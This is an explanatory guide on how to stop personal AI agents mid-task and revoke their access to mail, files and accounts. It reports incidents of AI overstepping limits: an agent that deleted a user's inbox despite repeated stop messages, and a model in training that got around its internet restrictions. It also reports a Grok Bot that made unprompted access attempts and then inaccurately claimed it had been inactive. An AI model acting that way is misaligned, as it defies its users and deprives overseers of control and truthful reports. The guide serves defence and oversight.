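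Her mail service may not offer all these choices. If it can only separate reading from sending, she should pick read-only access and send the agent's suggested replies herself. If she also grants permission to send, only the harness enforces the limit of one approved message, and anyone who copied the token could send mail without her approval. She should set limits at the mail service where she can, and use the agent's own settings only for the rest.

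She should also check that revoking the agent's access to her mail works before she relies on it. She can disconnect the agent one evening and check that no briefing arrives in the morning. This test only shows that the agent can't start new work with her mail. If she disconnects it while it is sending a message she has already approved, the message may still go out.

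## Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta Superintelligence. She had asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) quotes her as saying that the same routine had worked well on a small test inbox.

This time the agent started deleting messages. The screenshot she posted shows it running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm, she asked from her phone what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent. She had to terminate it from there, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident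 1542* (2026), which summarises a press report.

### Why the messages failed

Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces the older parts of a conversation with a shorter version when it becomes too long for the model to handle. She said her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and her instruction to wait got lost. That would explain why the agent began deleting without approval, but not why it continued after she had told it three more times to stop, since those messages were new.

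PC Gamer (2026) reported a possible explanation from someone on X, who claimed that OpenClaw aborts its current task if the user sends the single word "stop", and that the user has to repeat the word if several tasks are waiting. Yue's screenshots show several variations but never "stop" alone. If the claim is right, the harness probably passed her messages to the model as ordinary text, and the model did not act on them or received them too late. Yue agreed that she had made a "rookie mistake", but she meant her overconfidence after weeks of success with the test inbox. PC Gamer's reporter wondered whether the incident was real.

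The screenshots aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. But a stop command that works only in one exact form is a poor emergency control, because people in a hurry add words. A harness could treat any short message containing "stop" as a command. It would sometimes halt a task by mistake, but that usually harms the user less than a missed stop.

### Five ways to stop an agent

The table ranks the usual methods by how well they stop an agent on the user's own device, starting with the weakest.

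| Method | What it halts | What it can leave running | Does it depend on the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | The current task, if the harness or the model acts on the message | Everything | Yes, on the harness and often on the model too |
| Pause button in the agent's app | The model's next steps | Actions already under way, including parallel ones | Yes, on the harness |
| Cutting the network or a credential | Calls to a cloud model, or new actions in one online account | Commands working on local files, and access through other credentials | No, unless the agent can restore the connection |
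| Ending all processes under the agent's account | The agent's work on the device | Jobs on the maker's servers, and requests that online services have already accepted | No, unless the agent has administrator rights |
| Switching off the device | Everything on the device | The same jobs and requests as in the row above | No |

A pause button is a better way to stop an agent than a message because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but it works only if the harness actually pauses the agent.

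Cutting the network prevents a cloud-based model from choosing another step. But if the agent has already started a script that deletes local files, the script will keep running. An agent that still has some access may also look for a way around the block. OpenAI found that a new model that can work for long periods often kept trying when it met such limits, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

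Ending processes works better, provided that Ruth ends every one and then disables the agent's account, as she has practised. Otherwise a sub-agent or script may keep running. If the whole procedure takes more than a few seconds, she should hold down the power button.

Neither method reaches the morning briefing, so for that job she still has to cut the mail credential.

Yue's effective ways to stop her agent were on another machine, and from her phone she could use only the weakest method. Ruth also instructs her agent by phone, so she needs a way to stop it from there without the chat app. She can save a link to her mail service's security page and use it to revoke the agent's access to her mailbox. For the files on her laptop, she could set up remote access to the administrator account, but that creates another way into the laptop that she has to protect. The owner of a desktop computer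 without a battery could cut its power with a remote-controlled socket, as long as the agent can't control the socket.

### Four conditions for a stop

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested what happens when someone pauses or cancels a task in six open-source frameworks, which are kits that developers use to build harnesses. He set four conditions for a reliable stop:

1. While a task is paused for approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
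2. An action that the user has rejected never takes effect.
3. When a task resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the user has been told that a task was cancelled or ran out of time, nothing more from it takes effect.

Khan judges all four conditions at the commit point. An email counts as sent when the agent hands it over for delivery, even if the model wrote it much earlier. A model could therefore keep producing text after a stop without violating the fourth condition, as long as none of that text leads to an action. The agent may also still be acting after text stops appearing in the chat window.

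The frameworks' makers don't formally promise to meet these conditions. Khan inferred them from the names of the controls and from the documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes pausing the whole workflow, not one branch of it. He therefore describes the failures as a mismatch with what users would expect, and leaves open whether each one is a bug or a deliberate design.

### Actions that finish while the user is deciding

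A model can request several actions at once, and many harnesses run them in parallel to save time. Suppose Ruth is thinking of cancelling a weekend away with a friend, and her agent needs approval to cancel bookings but not to send this particular message:

1. The model requests two actions together: cancelling the hotel and telling the friend that the trip is off.
2. The harness starts both.
3. The cancellation reaches the approval step and pauses, and a question appears on Ruth's phone.
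4. The message has no approval step of its own, so the harness sends it.
5. Ruth refuses the cancellation. She still has a hotel room, but her friend thinks the trip is off.

Khan calls this a sibling leak, because the approval step pauses its own branch but not the branch running beside it. Ruth can't prevent it by answering faster, since the message goes out during the same step that raises the question. Khan tested five pause lengths in LangGraph, from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each, and the parallel action took effect during the pause in every run.

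Most of his framework tests didn't use a language model. Each was a small program containing one control and an action that wrote a log entry at its commit point. The log showed whether the action had taken effect during the pause.

The leak appeared in all five frameworks that offer approval before execution: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Because two of these are versions of LangGraph, the results cover four independent designs. The sixth framework, CrewAI, collects feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval step to bypass.

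Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when the leak occurs. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval question took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 that came in a later step or depended on the approval did. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the leak by never putting a consequential action in the same step as an approval.

Cancelling a task was also unreliable. In each of the six frameworks, Khan found at least one setup in which an action took effect after the framework had acknowledged the cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the action ran on a separate thread, a strand of the program that the cancellation didn't interrupt.

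The frameworks differed more on the other controls. Both versions of LangGraph repeat a step from the beginning when a task resumes, so an email sent just before the pause goes out twice. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's kit keep a record of completed work, which avoids this. OpenAI's kit also doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which is better than letting a developer rely on a limit that doesn't work. CrewAI accepted such a limit but reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect.

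### How often the leak happens

To see whether real models trigger the fault, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph and ran each 300 times. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's model never triggered it.

The leak occurred every time a model requested the relevant actions together. This result was almost certain in advance, because Khan's workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. The experiment in effect measured how often models make such requests, and he used three tasks known to encourage them, so the overall rate of 18% can't be used to estimate the rate in everyday use. On a broader set of ten tasks, also written for the study, GPT-4o made such requests 14% of the time and Claude 4%.

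The results on ordinary tasks were more reassuring. Khan ran two models on τ-bench, an existing benchmark that includes shop and airline tasks. In 71 sets of requests that included an action needing approval, the models never combined that action with a harmless lookup. They usually gathered information in parallel, then made changes one at a time. Khan calls the everyday fault latent, meaning that the software contains it but the models' habits rarely trigger it.

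Those habits depend on the task. GPT-4o requested two changes at once in 9 of its 52 sets on the same benchmark. When Khan gave it jobs with two independent changes, such as publishing software and announcing it, it requested both together in all 500 runs. Cancelling a hotel and telling a friend is one such job. An update to the model could also change its habits even if Ruth's settings stayed the same.

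Khan searched the frameworks' public bug reports and found 13 about related failures, including a LlamaIndex task that ran to completion after its user cancelled it. None was about a parallel action taking effect while someone was deciding. Khan points out that users may not notice when this happens. Even so, the reports aren't evidence that it has harmed anyone.

*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by a single author, who also built the remedy it recommends. The findings about the frameworks are stronger, because the test programs are small and others can run them on the same versions. The percentages for the models depend much more on his choice of tasks. He didn't test finished consumer products, so Ruth can't assume that her agent has the fault.

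She can use two harmless actions to test whether the pause covers everything the agent is doing. She asks the agent to email her a test message, which needs approval, and at the same time to add a test entry to her calendar, which doesn't. Then she leaves the approval request unanswered and looks at the calendar. If the entry appears, the pause doesn't cover everything. If it doesn't appear, the result is less conclusive, because the model may have planned the two actions one after the other.

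### A gate outside the harness

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that decides whether each action may go ahead. A tool has to submit its action to the gate and wait for an answer before doing anything outside the agent. The gate makes these checks in order:

1. If the user has cancelled the task, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action, it refuses the repeat.
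3. If the user has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until the user decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

In Ruth's example, the harness would still start both actions, but the gate would hold the message to her friend if she had marked it as needing approval. Otherwise, the gate would release it even while the hotel question was unresolved. So she has to think about which actions belong together, or require approval for all messages.

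When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action took effect during a pause. The gate added about a millisecond to each change and didn't refuse any legitimate change in the τ-bench tasks. However, it can recognise a repeated action only if the tool submits it with the same identifier each time. If the harness creates a new identifier for each attempt, the gate can release the action twice.

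If Ruth cancels a task just after the gate has released an email, the email may still go out. The same may happen if she disconnects the agent from her mail at that point.

Like PORTICO, the gate also depends on complete mediation, which is hard to achieve for agents that can run general commands. Yue's agent deleted mail through such commands, so a gate attached only to a "delete mail" tool wouldn't have stopped it.

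Khan therefore also used the operating system to enforce the gate, restricting the tools' processes so that they could reach only the gate's network address. A tool that a developer forgot to connect to the gate then fails with an error instead of acting unchecked. Changes to local files don't use the network, so they need a separate restriction. His demonstrations relied on Linux features, so people with Windows or a Mac would need the agent's maker to build something equivalent.

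A simpler remedy would suit many personal agents. The harness could look things up in parallel but make changes one at a time, and start no change while a question is open. Khan accepts this as a legitimate design, though a somewhat slower one. It would add a few seconds to most of Ruth's tasks.

### How much damage happens before a stop takes hold

Even a stop that meets all four conditions comes after some damage. If an agent does harm at a steady rate, the total is:

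harm = rate × (time to notice + time for the stop to take effect)

Suppose an agent deletes two messages a second, the user notices after 60 seconds, and the stop takes effect 35 seconds later. The agent deletes 2 × (60 + 35) = 190 messages, 120 of them before the user notices.

The 35 seconds come from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a system for stopping models in the company's research. OpenAI announced it in November 2026, after a model in training got around its internet restrictions in September. Each research job has an identification number, and the servers that run the model check with Control Room before they answer a request from that job. They refuse the request if a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, and they refuse every request if Control Room fails. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the control in the servers because researchers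 constantly change the code of their jobs, while the servers run a smaller and more uniform set of programs.

OpenAI says a job can keep making progress for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives an instruction to stop it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The delay comes from a cache that temporarily stores authorisations to help the system handle the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

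The figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, which can be far longer. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reported that in the September incident, OpenAI's staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to shut the job down. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. At two deletions a second, an agent could delete 3,600 messages in 30 minutes, compared with 70 in 35 seconds.

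It also leaves out what the job's own code does after the stop. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) describes the code as still running but unable to get answers from the model. If the model had already supplied a script that deletes files, cutting off the model wouldn't necessarily stop the script.

Clubic adds that no independent body has published a check of the 35-second figure, and that Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. OpenAI has separate ways to shut those down. The figure is only a convenient example for a personal agent. Ending a process on a laptop is usually much quicker, but reaching the laptop may take the user that long.

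The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Messages deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × (60 + 35) | 190 |
| The stop takes effect immediately | 2 × 60 | 120 |
| The user notices after 10 seconds | 2 × (10 + 35) | 90 |
| A monitor orders a stop after 10 deletions | 10 + 2 × 35 | 80 |
| The agent can delete one message every 10 seconds | 0.1 × (60 + 35) | About 10 |
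| The agent needs new approval after 20 deletions | Fixed limit | 20 |

In this example, noticing the problem sooner helps more than stopping the agent faster. But once a monitor orders the stop automatically, most of the remaining deletions happen during the 35 seconds the stop takes, so a faster stop then helps more. According to Clubic, OpenAI already lets its monitoring model stop a job without waiting for a person if the case is serious enough.

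The two limits in the last rows work even if nobody is watching. The fixed limit is especially useful overnight, because the damage can't exceed 20 messages however long Ruth sleeps. Something outside the agent, such as the mail service or a gate, has to enforce this limit, and the limit has to count messages instead of commands. Otherwise, one command to trash everything older than a certain date could remove thousands of messages and count as a single deletion.

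The formula helps little with a single large action, such as a transfer of Ruth's savings. All of the harm occurs at one commit point, so a stop must come before that point to be effective. This is a good reason to require approval for every payment, even when the agent has a good record.

### Leaving half-finished work in a safe state

Stopping an agent quickly can leave a task half done. Khan's conditions don't cover undoing an action or completing one that has several phases, so a designer has to plan for these separately. The aim is to leave the unfinished task in a safe state, where it can stay as it is without causing further harm and the user can find out which parts are complete.

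A single email is safe while it is still a draft, but batches are harder to stop safely. If she stops the agent after it has sent 12 of 30 invitations, she needs to know which 12, and the mail service's "Sent" folder is better evidence than the agent's own report. A 30-second delay before sending would move the commit point and give her time to stop the most recent messages. For deletions, the agent should be able to move messages to the trash but not empty it, so that she could restore the 190 deleted messages in the example.

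**Payments.** In many card payments, the shop first reserves the money and later collects it. Khan treats the collection as the commit point. If the agent stops between the two, the reservation will normally lapse, though Ruth may be unable to spend that money for a few days. It is worse if the agent stops after sending a payment request but before receiving the answer. Neither Ruth nor the agent then has confirmation of whether the payment went through, and trying again could charge her twice. Payment services can prevent a double charge with an idempotency key, a unique identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request. Ruth should still check with the bank or the shop before she lets the agent try again.

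**File moves.** Moving a file within one disk usually changes only its recorded location, so after a stop the file is in either the old place or the new one. Moving it to another disk means copying it and then deleting the original. This is safe if the agent checks that the copy is complete before it deletes the original, because a stop at any moment then leaves at least one good copy. An agent that writes its own script for the job may get the order wrong. The Friday sorting job should also record each move in a file that Ruth can read, so she can reverse the moves if she doesn't like the result.

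Some work is dangerous to interrupt. If the laptop loses power while installing an operating system update, it may not start again. Ruth installs these updates herself from the administrator account, so she will rarely have to choose between stopping the agent and finishing an update.

If a designer gives the agent five seconds to tidy up after a stop command, the agent in the example could make ten more deletions, and an agent with a reason to keep going could use the time for something else. If a task needs this period, a program outside the agent should enforce the limit and allow the agent only to finish its current item. It is better to divide the work into small steps that are safe to interrupt, because a crash or an empty battery also leaves no time to tidy up.

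A resumed agent may repeat work or continue with the instruction that caused the trouble. Ruth should look through the "Sent" folder, her bank account and the record of file moves, then start a new task that covers only what is left. She should also restate every limit that still applies, because the agent may no longer have the limit she gave it at the start.

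## Revoking access that has spread to other services

If Ruth stops her agent, its tokens for her mail, calendar, password manager and chat app still work. She has to revoke each one at the service that issued it, and a "disconnected" message can mean several different things.

### How a token keeps access alive

When Ruth connected the agent to her mailbox, the mail service recorded her consent. This record is called the authorization grant, and the tokens for that connection depend on it. The agent's software then uses them in a cycle:

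1. It sends the refresh token to the authorization server, the part of the mail service that issues tokens.
2. The authorization server checks that the refresh token is still valid and returns an access token.
3. The software attaches the access token to each request to read or send mail.
4. The mail server checks the access token and carries out the request.
5. When the access token expires, the software goes back to the first step.

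Revoking the refresh token breaks this cycle at the second step, so the agent gets no new access tokens. Whether an access token it already has keeps working depends on how the mail server checks it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In one, the access token is only a reference to data held by the authorization server, and the mail server must look up that data each time the token is used, so a revocation takes effect at the agent's next request.

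In the other design, the token is self-contained. The mail server can check it without contacting the authorization server, just as an inspector can check the date printed on a train ticket without phoning the ticket office. A revoked token therefore keeps working until it expires, unless the service has built an extra connection to tell the mail server about revocations.

An access token can stay valid for up to an hour after the user thinks the agent is disconnected, according to Keshari's *Revoke an AI Agent's Email Access*, a guide from Nylas, whose software connects programs to mailboxes. An agent that deletes two messages a second could delete 7,200 in that time. Token lifetimes may be longer or shorter at other services, so Ruth should check each service's documentation.

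### What the revocation standard promises

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009) defines how an app can tell a service that it no longer needs a token. A service that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that it can revoke access tokens. If it can do both, revoking a refresh token should also end the access tokens from the same grant. When an app revokes only an access token, the service can choose whether to revoke the refresh token too, so the app may keep a working refresh token.

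Revocation is supposed to take effect immediately, but some of a service's servers may receive it later than others. Lodderstedt and colleagues ask services to keep this delay short but set no maximum.

The standard relies on the app to send the revocation request, and a service accepts the request only for tokens that it issued to that app. A "disconnect" button in the agent's settings therefore works only if the maker's software sends the request. Keshari explains that Nylas's "revoke" command deletes the grant at the server, while its "remove" command deletes only the local record and leaves the grant valid. A user who saw the connection disappear from a list on her computer couldn't tell which had happened.

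Even a success message from the service doesn't prove that access was revoked, because the service sends the same success code whether it has revoked a valid token or received an invalid one. This design is sensible, since an invalid token is already useless and the app couldn't do anything helpful with an error. But if faulty software sends the wrong string of characters, it will get a success code while the real token keeps working.

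Ruth can avoid both problems by ending the grant herself on the mail service's own security page, though access tokens already in use may keep working for a while. Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, offers a "kill switch" for agents with the same limitation. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server by hand. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but the old ones remain valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. Nothing triggers the switch automatically, so somebody has to notice the problem first.

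### Revoking too little and revoking too much

Revocation gets harder when the holder of a right has passed it on. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) addresses this problem for an early IBM database in which users could share their rights to a table. Its rule is that revoking a grant should leave everyone's rights as if that grant had never been made. The database therefore also has to remove any rights that depended on that grant, and any that depended on those, a process called recursive revocation.

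Suppose Ruth's document folder worked this way, and she had also allowed her brother to share it:

1. At 9:00, Ruth gives the agent access to the folder.
2. At 9:10, the agent gives its sub-agent access.
3. At 9:20, Ruth's brother gives the agent access too.
4. At 9:30, Ruth revokes the access she gave at 9:00.

The sub-agent loses its access because Ruth's permission was the only one the agent had to pass on at 9:10. The agent keeps its own access because her brother's permission is still valid.

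Whether this is the right result depends on what Ruth wanted. It's fine if she was only tidying up permissions she no longer needed, but if she was trying to get a misbehaving agent out of her folder, she has revoked too little. However, a rule that removed every permission connected with the agent could revoke too much. It might delete her brother's own access, or stop a job he had set up with the agent on his own files.

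Hagström and colleagues (2001) sorted revocations into eight types by whether they also reach people to whom the holder passed the right, whether they override permission the holder got from someone else, and whether they prevent anyone from granting the right again later. Ruth wants all three for a misbehaving agent. The "remove access" button at a mail service generally does only part of the first, since it ends the tokens from that grant but leaves a forwarding rule that the agent created. It also doesn't prevent a new grant, so an agent that could still sign in as Ruth could reconnect itself.

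Designers of capability systems found another solution. In these systems, a program can access a file because it holds an unforgeable reference to it, and it may be able to give copies of that reference to other programs. Since the owner could not hope to track down every copy, she can instead give out a reference to an intermediary, a small program that passes requests on to the file. Switching off the intermediary makes every copy useless, including those she doesn't know about. It also cuts off everyone who uses that intermediary, so she needs a separate one for each party she may want to cut off individually. For the same reason, Ruth should never let two agents share a token.

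### When every step succeeds and the agent still acts

Copies of tokens are only one kind of carrier. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, count anything that can preserve, pass on or use the agent's authority. Besides tasks and the processes they start, their list includes the following:

| Carrier | Example | Why ending the agent's process isn't enough |
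|---|---|---|
| Delegated credential | A second token for a sub-agent | The service may treat it as separate from the first |
| Session | A website where the agent is still logged in | The login exists on the website's servers |
| Queue or retry record | An email that the mail service will try to deliver again | The service has already accepted it |
| Timer or scheduled job | The 7:00 briefing | It starts by itself on another computer |
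| Webhook | An instruction to notify a web address whenever mail arrives | The mail service sends the notice without being asked again |
| Reservation | A hotel room on hold until payment | Another program can complete the booking |
| Operation at a provider | A bank transfer in progress | The bank's own systems are carrying it out |

Zhu and Wang give an abstract counterexample to the idea that an agent has lost its authority once cancellation, token revocation and process exit have all succeeded. With a hotel booking, it might look like this:

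1. At 19:58, the agent reserves a room. It also puts a request to confirm the booking in the travel company's queue.
2. At 20:00, Ruth cancels the task, and the travel company acknowledges this.
3. At 20:01, she revokes the agent's token.
4. At 20:02, the agent's process ends.
5. At 20:05, the company's booking program reaches the request in the queue, confirms the room and charges her card.

Every confirmation Ruth received was true. The booking program didn't need the token at 20:05, because the company had already checked it when it accepted the request. Zhu and Wang infer this from how such systems work, not from observing a real company, but queues exist so that work can continue after the sender has gone.

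Shutting down the booking program would prevent the charge, but it would also stop everyone else's bookings. Zhu and Wang therefore want the revocation to reach all work that depends on Ruth's permission and leave other people's permissions alone. If her brother had separately authorised the same booking, it could go ahead on his permission, provided the company checked that his permission was still valid and recorded the change. If the booking needed both of them to agree, the company would have to drop it.

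### The cut, the fence and the three verdicts

Zhu and Wang's remedy starts with a cut, a recorded moment at which the old permission ends. After the cut, nobody can use that permission to issue a new token or pass on a right. The system also makes a fixed list of the services involved and the messages still in transit between them.

The cut doesn't reach those services, so each needs a fence, a check that, once in place, refuses every action relying on the old permission. The service has to make this check at the point where the action takes effect. In the hotel example, the company would have to check again immediately before confirming the room, because a check made as requests enter the queue would miss any already in it.

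An action can still get through after the cut if it reaches a service before the fence does. Zhu and Wang accept this but require the service to issue a receipt for each such action, so that nobody mistakes it for one that arrived after the fence. They also require the messages sent to exactly match those received or refused. Otherwise, two services could both truthfully report that they had no work left while a message from one to the other was still in transit.

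A separate program then examines the evidence and returns one of three verdicts:

- **Ended** means that every service on the list has put up its fence, and the evidence accounts for every carrier and message.
- **Not ended** means that there is evidence of something still open, such as a job that can run or a message that nobody has received.
- **Cannot tell** means that there is no evidence of anything open, but some of the evidence needed for "ended" is missing or contradictory.

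A single open job is enough to conclude "not ended", even if other evidence is missing. "Cannot tell" does not become "ended" because time has passed or because the agent says it has stopped. Even when the work has ended, the room may already be booked, and the agent still knows whatever it has read.

A service that reports nothing can never get the verdict "ended". Suppose two travel companies both answer "cancelled" and then provide no further information. One has deleted the booking request, but the other will carry it out on Monday. Ruth has the same information from both, so any verdict based on it must be the same for both. Either "ended" or "not ended" would then be wrong for one of them. Ruth could tell them apart only with a further fact, such as an expiry time that the company is known to enforce.

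Zhu and Wang tested a small version of the system in 17 cases. In five of them, a worker process had an action scheduled before anyone intervened, and it acknowledged a cancellation before attempting the action:

| Intervention | Cases | Did the late action go through? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Cancellation and a cut | 1 | Yes |
| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | 2 | No, in both |

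Because the timing was the same throughout, the comparison shows that the fence made the difference. It also held when the system restarted and when a second process tried to act on outdated information. In two other cases, where a service was silent or had no fence, the verdict was "cannot tell". All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checking program agreed on all 17 and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified. They had recalculated those records' digital fingerprints, so the program had to find errors in the content.

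These perfect scores come from a local simulation without a real mail service or bank, and Zhu and Wang chose the expected outcomes and wrote both programs. The tests show that the design does what they intended in these cases, but not that any company will build the fences and issue the receipts. The proofs also assume that every action passes through a listed service, the same complete mediation that PORTICO and SoundGate need. Ruth can't get such a certificate for her own accounts today, but she can apply the three verdicts by hand.

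### Grok Bot's background checks

Grok Bot tried 31 times, unprompted, to open its owners' apps, which shows what can happen when a user refuses something in conversation but the agent's connections stay in place. According to xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, the bot can use a persistent cloud computer and continue in the background.

One owner, a NewCore employee, gave his bot several jobs in an afternoon and turned down four offers to do such work regularly, according to NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026). Those refusals were narrower than an order to stop. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* quotes the bot's reply: "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins." The conversation ended at 16:14. At 7:46 the next morning, the bot tried to open his Google Calendar, and a minute later it tried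 Gmail and GitHub. Buzzarena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation* reports that 12 of the 31 attempts came that morning, so most of them weren't a response to being refused.

The attempts failed because NewCore had placed a gateway between the bots and the services, much like the intermediary in a capability system. The gateway held each request and notified the owner, who had three minutes to approve it before it expired. The owner had approved some reads the day before, but each approval covered one request and gave the bot nothing it could reuse.

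xAI's support team told NewCore that the attempts came from a built-in feature called proactive check-ins, in which the bot looks through connected services for useful things to do. xAI's servers start these checks, so closing the laptop has no effect on them. Turning down a recurring job didn't switch them off, and neither does muting notifications, as SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d'un salarié* explains. The owner had refused the routines that he could see and had no setting for the checks that he couldn't.

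When he asked the bot what it had done overnight, it wrongly answered that it had been inactive. NewCore thinks this was probably because the background checks don't appear in the history the model can consult, so the answer wasn't necessarily a lie. The gateway's log was the only record of the attempts.

NewCore sells this gateway, so it has a commercial interest here. The accounts also belonged to its own employees, and xAI's explanation is public only through NewCore. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands* reports that xAI didn't answer questions from Ars Technica. But xAI added a switch on 12 November, eight days after NewCore contacted it, which makes the basic finding credible. The checks stay on unless an administrator turns them off. Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri* adds that all 31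 attempts were requests to read, although the connections also allowed the bot to send emails and change appointments.

xAI advises users to delete a connector, or revoke its authorization at the source service, when they no longer need it. The second is safer, because it doesn't depend on xAI's software passing the revocation on. xAI also tells users to sign out of services that the bot shouldn't use any more. This matters because a website login creates a session, which may not appear in a list of connected apps. Rebuilding the bot's cloud computer doesn't help, since xAI says that a rebuild removes installed apps but keeps files and logins.

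### Revoking everything Ruth granted

Suppose Ruth decides at 20:00 on Thursday to revoke all of her agent's access. The agent has its own account on the laptop and a separate password vault with the logins for three websites. The Friday sorting job runs at 18:00. The timeline assumes access tokens for her mail and calendar last an hour and neither service cancels them early.

| Minute | What Ruth does or waits for | What this ends | What may remain |
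|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ends the agent's processes and disables its laptop account | Folder access, the sub-agent and the Friday job | All access outside the laptop |
| 2 | Removes the agent on the mail service's security page | The mail refresh token | An access token, until minute 62 |
| 4 | Does the same at the calendar service | The calendar refresh token | An access token, until minute 64 |
| 6 | Cancels the agent's token in the password manager | Access to the agent's vault | Passwords that the agent has copied |
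| 8 | Removes the agent from the chat app | The chat token | Messages already sent |
| 10 | Deletes the morning job on the maker's website and turns off any background checks | The 7:00 briefing | Activity that the website doesn't show |
| 12 | Changes the three website passwords and signs out all devices there | Copied passwords and open sessions | Orders that the websites have accepted |
| 20 | Looks for forwarding rules, scheduled emails, webhooks and shared links | Any that she finds and deletes | Any that she misses |
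| 65 | Checks the three websites again | Nothing, if her new passwords still work | |
| 660 | The time of the morning job passes | | |
| 1,320 | The time of the Friday job passes | | |

She cancels the vault token before changing the website passwords, and saves the new ones in her own vault, because otherwise the agent might read them. The check at minute 65 is necessary because the agent's last mail token may work until minute 62. Until then, anyone with that token could request a password reset at one of the websites and read the link in her inbox. If one of her new passwords has stopped working, somebody has probably reset it this way.

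The order can change in an emergency. If the agent is running on the maker's servers and deleting her mail, Ruth should start with the mail service and deal with the laptop afterwards. Signing out all devices revokes slightly too much, because it also logs her out on her own phone. But signing in again takes a few minutes, while a forgotten session could give the agent access for months.

The search at minute 20 is the least reliable step, since she may not know what to look for. Her mail settings should list forwarding rules, and her calendar should list the people who can see it. For purchases and bookings, she has to check recent orders at each company, because a request waiting in a queue may leave no other sign.

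### Testing the revocation

Ruth should test all of this once while the agent is behaving well. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill and recommends running it with agents that work as a team, so her sub-agent should be active too.

For the drill, she skips minute 0 and keeps both scheduled jobs. If she switched the agent off first, it would be silent whether or not its tokens still worked, so she couldn't tell if they did. She revokes its access at the outside services, then removes its laptop account's access to the document folder. The Friday job still runs, but it should fail.

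After minute 64, Ruth tests each old credential. She opens the agent on the laptop and asks it to read her newest email, list tomorrow's appointments and fill in a login. All three requests should fail, but this isn't conclusive, because the agent's software may have detected the disconnection and not tried the old credentials. She also tries the old website passwords herself in a private browser window. Someone with technical skills can send the old refresh token directly to the mail service, which should refuse to issue a new access token.

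The drill should last past each job's next scheduled run. No briefing should arrive at seven the next morning, and the files in the document folder should be unchanged after six in the evening. A monthly job would take a month to check, unless she sets it to run sooner for the drill.

Ruth checks the activity pages of her mail and calendar services for any successful access after the last token expired, because the agent's own account of what it did isn't good enough, as the Grok Bot case showed. She should also have checked these pages before the drill to confirm that they record the agent's ordinary reads. If a service doesn't log reads, an empty page doesn't show that the agent has stopped reading her data.

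She can then give each connection a verdict. Her results might look like this:

| Connection | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | The service refused the old token, but a forwarding rule is still sending copies to an unknown address | Not ended |
| Calendar | The service refused the old token and logged no later access | Ended |
| Document folder and Friday job | The job started, and the operating system refused it access | Ended |
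| Password manager | The service refused the token, and the old passwords no longer work | Ended |
| Chat app | The agent is gone from the list of connected apps, but the service keeps no log that Ruth can see | Cannot tell |
| Morning job | No briefing arrived, but the maker doesn't show what its servers did | Cannot tell |
| Sub-agent | It could no longer open the folder, and it had no other access | Ended |

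If she had tested only the token, the mail row would have looked fine despite the forwarding rule. Once she deletes the rule, she can send herself a test message and check that the mail service doesn't forward it.

"Cannot tell" doesn't always require more work. The morning job may still start on the maker's servers every day, but it can't read new mail if the mail service refuses its token. The chat app is harder because the service itself provides no evidence, but Ruth can ask its support team whether the old token is still valid. If she gets no clear answer, she should treat the connection as open and keep anything private out of the chats that the agent could read.

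## Leaving an agent for good, and taking back a device it controls

Even after Ruth revokes her agent's access, she may still depend on the accounts it opened and the backups it set up. If she wants to stop using the agent for good, she should have it hand these over while it still can. But if it controls her laptop or her account recovery, she has to take back control first.

### An orderly departure

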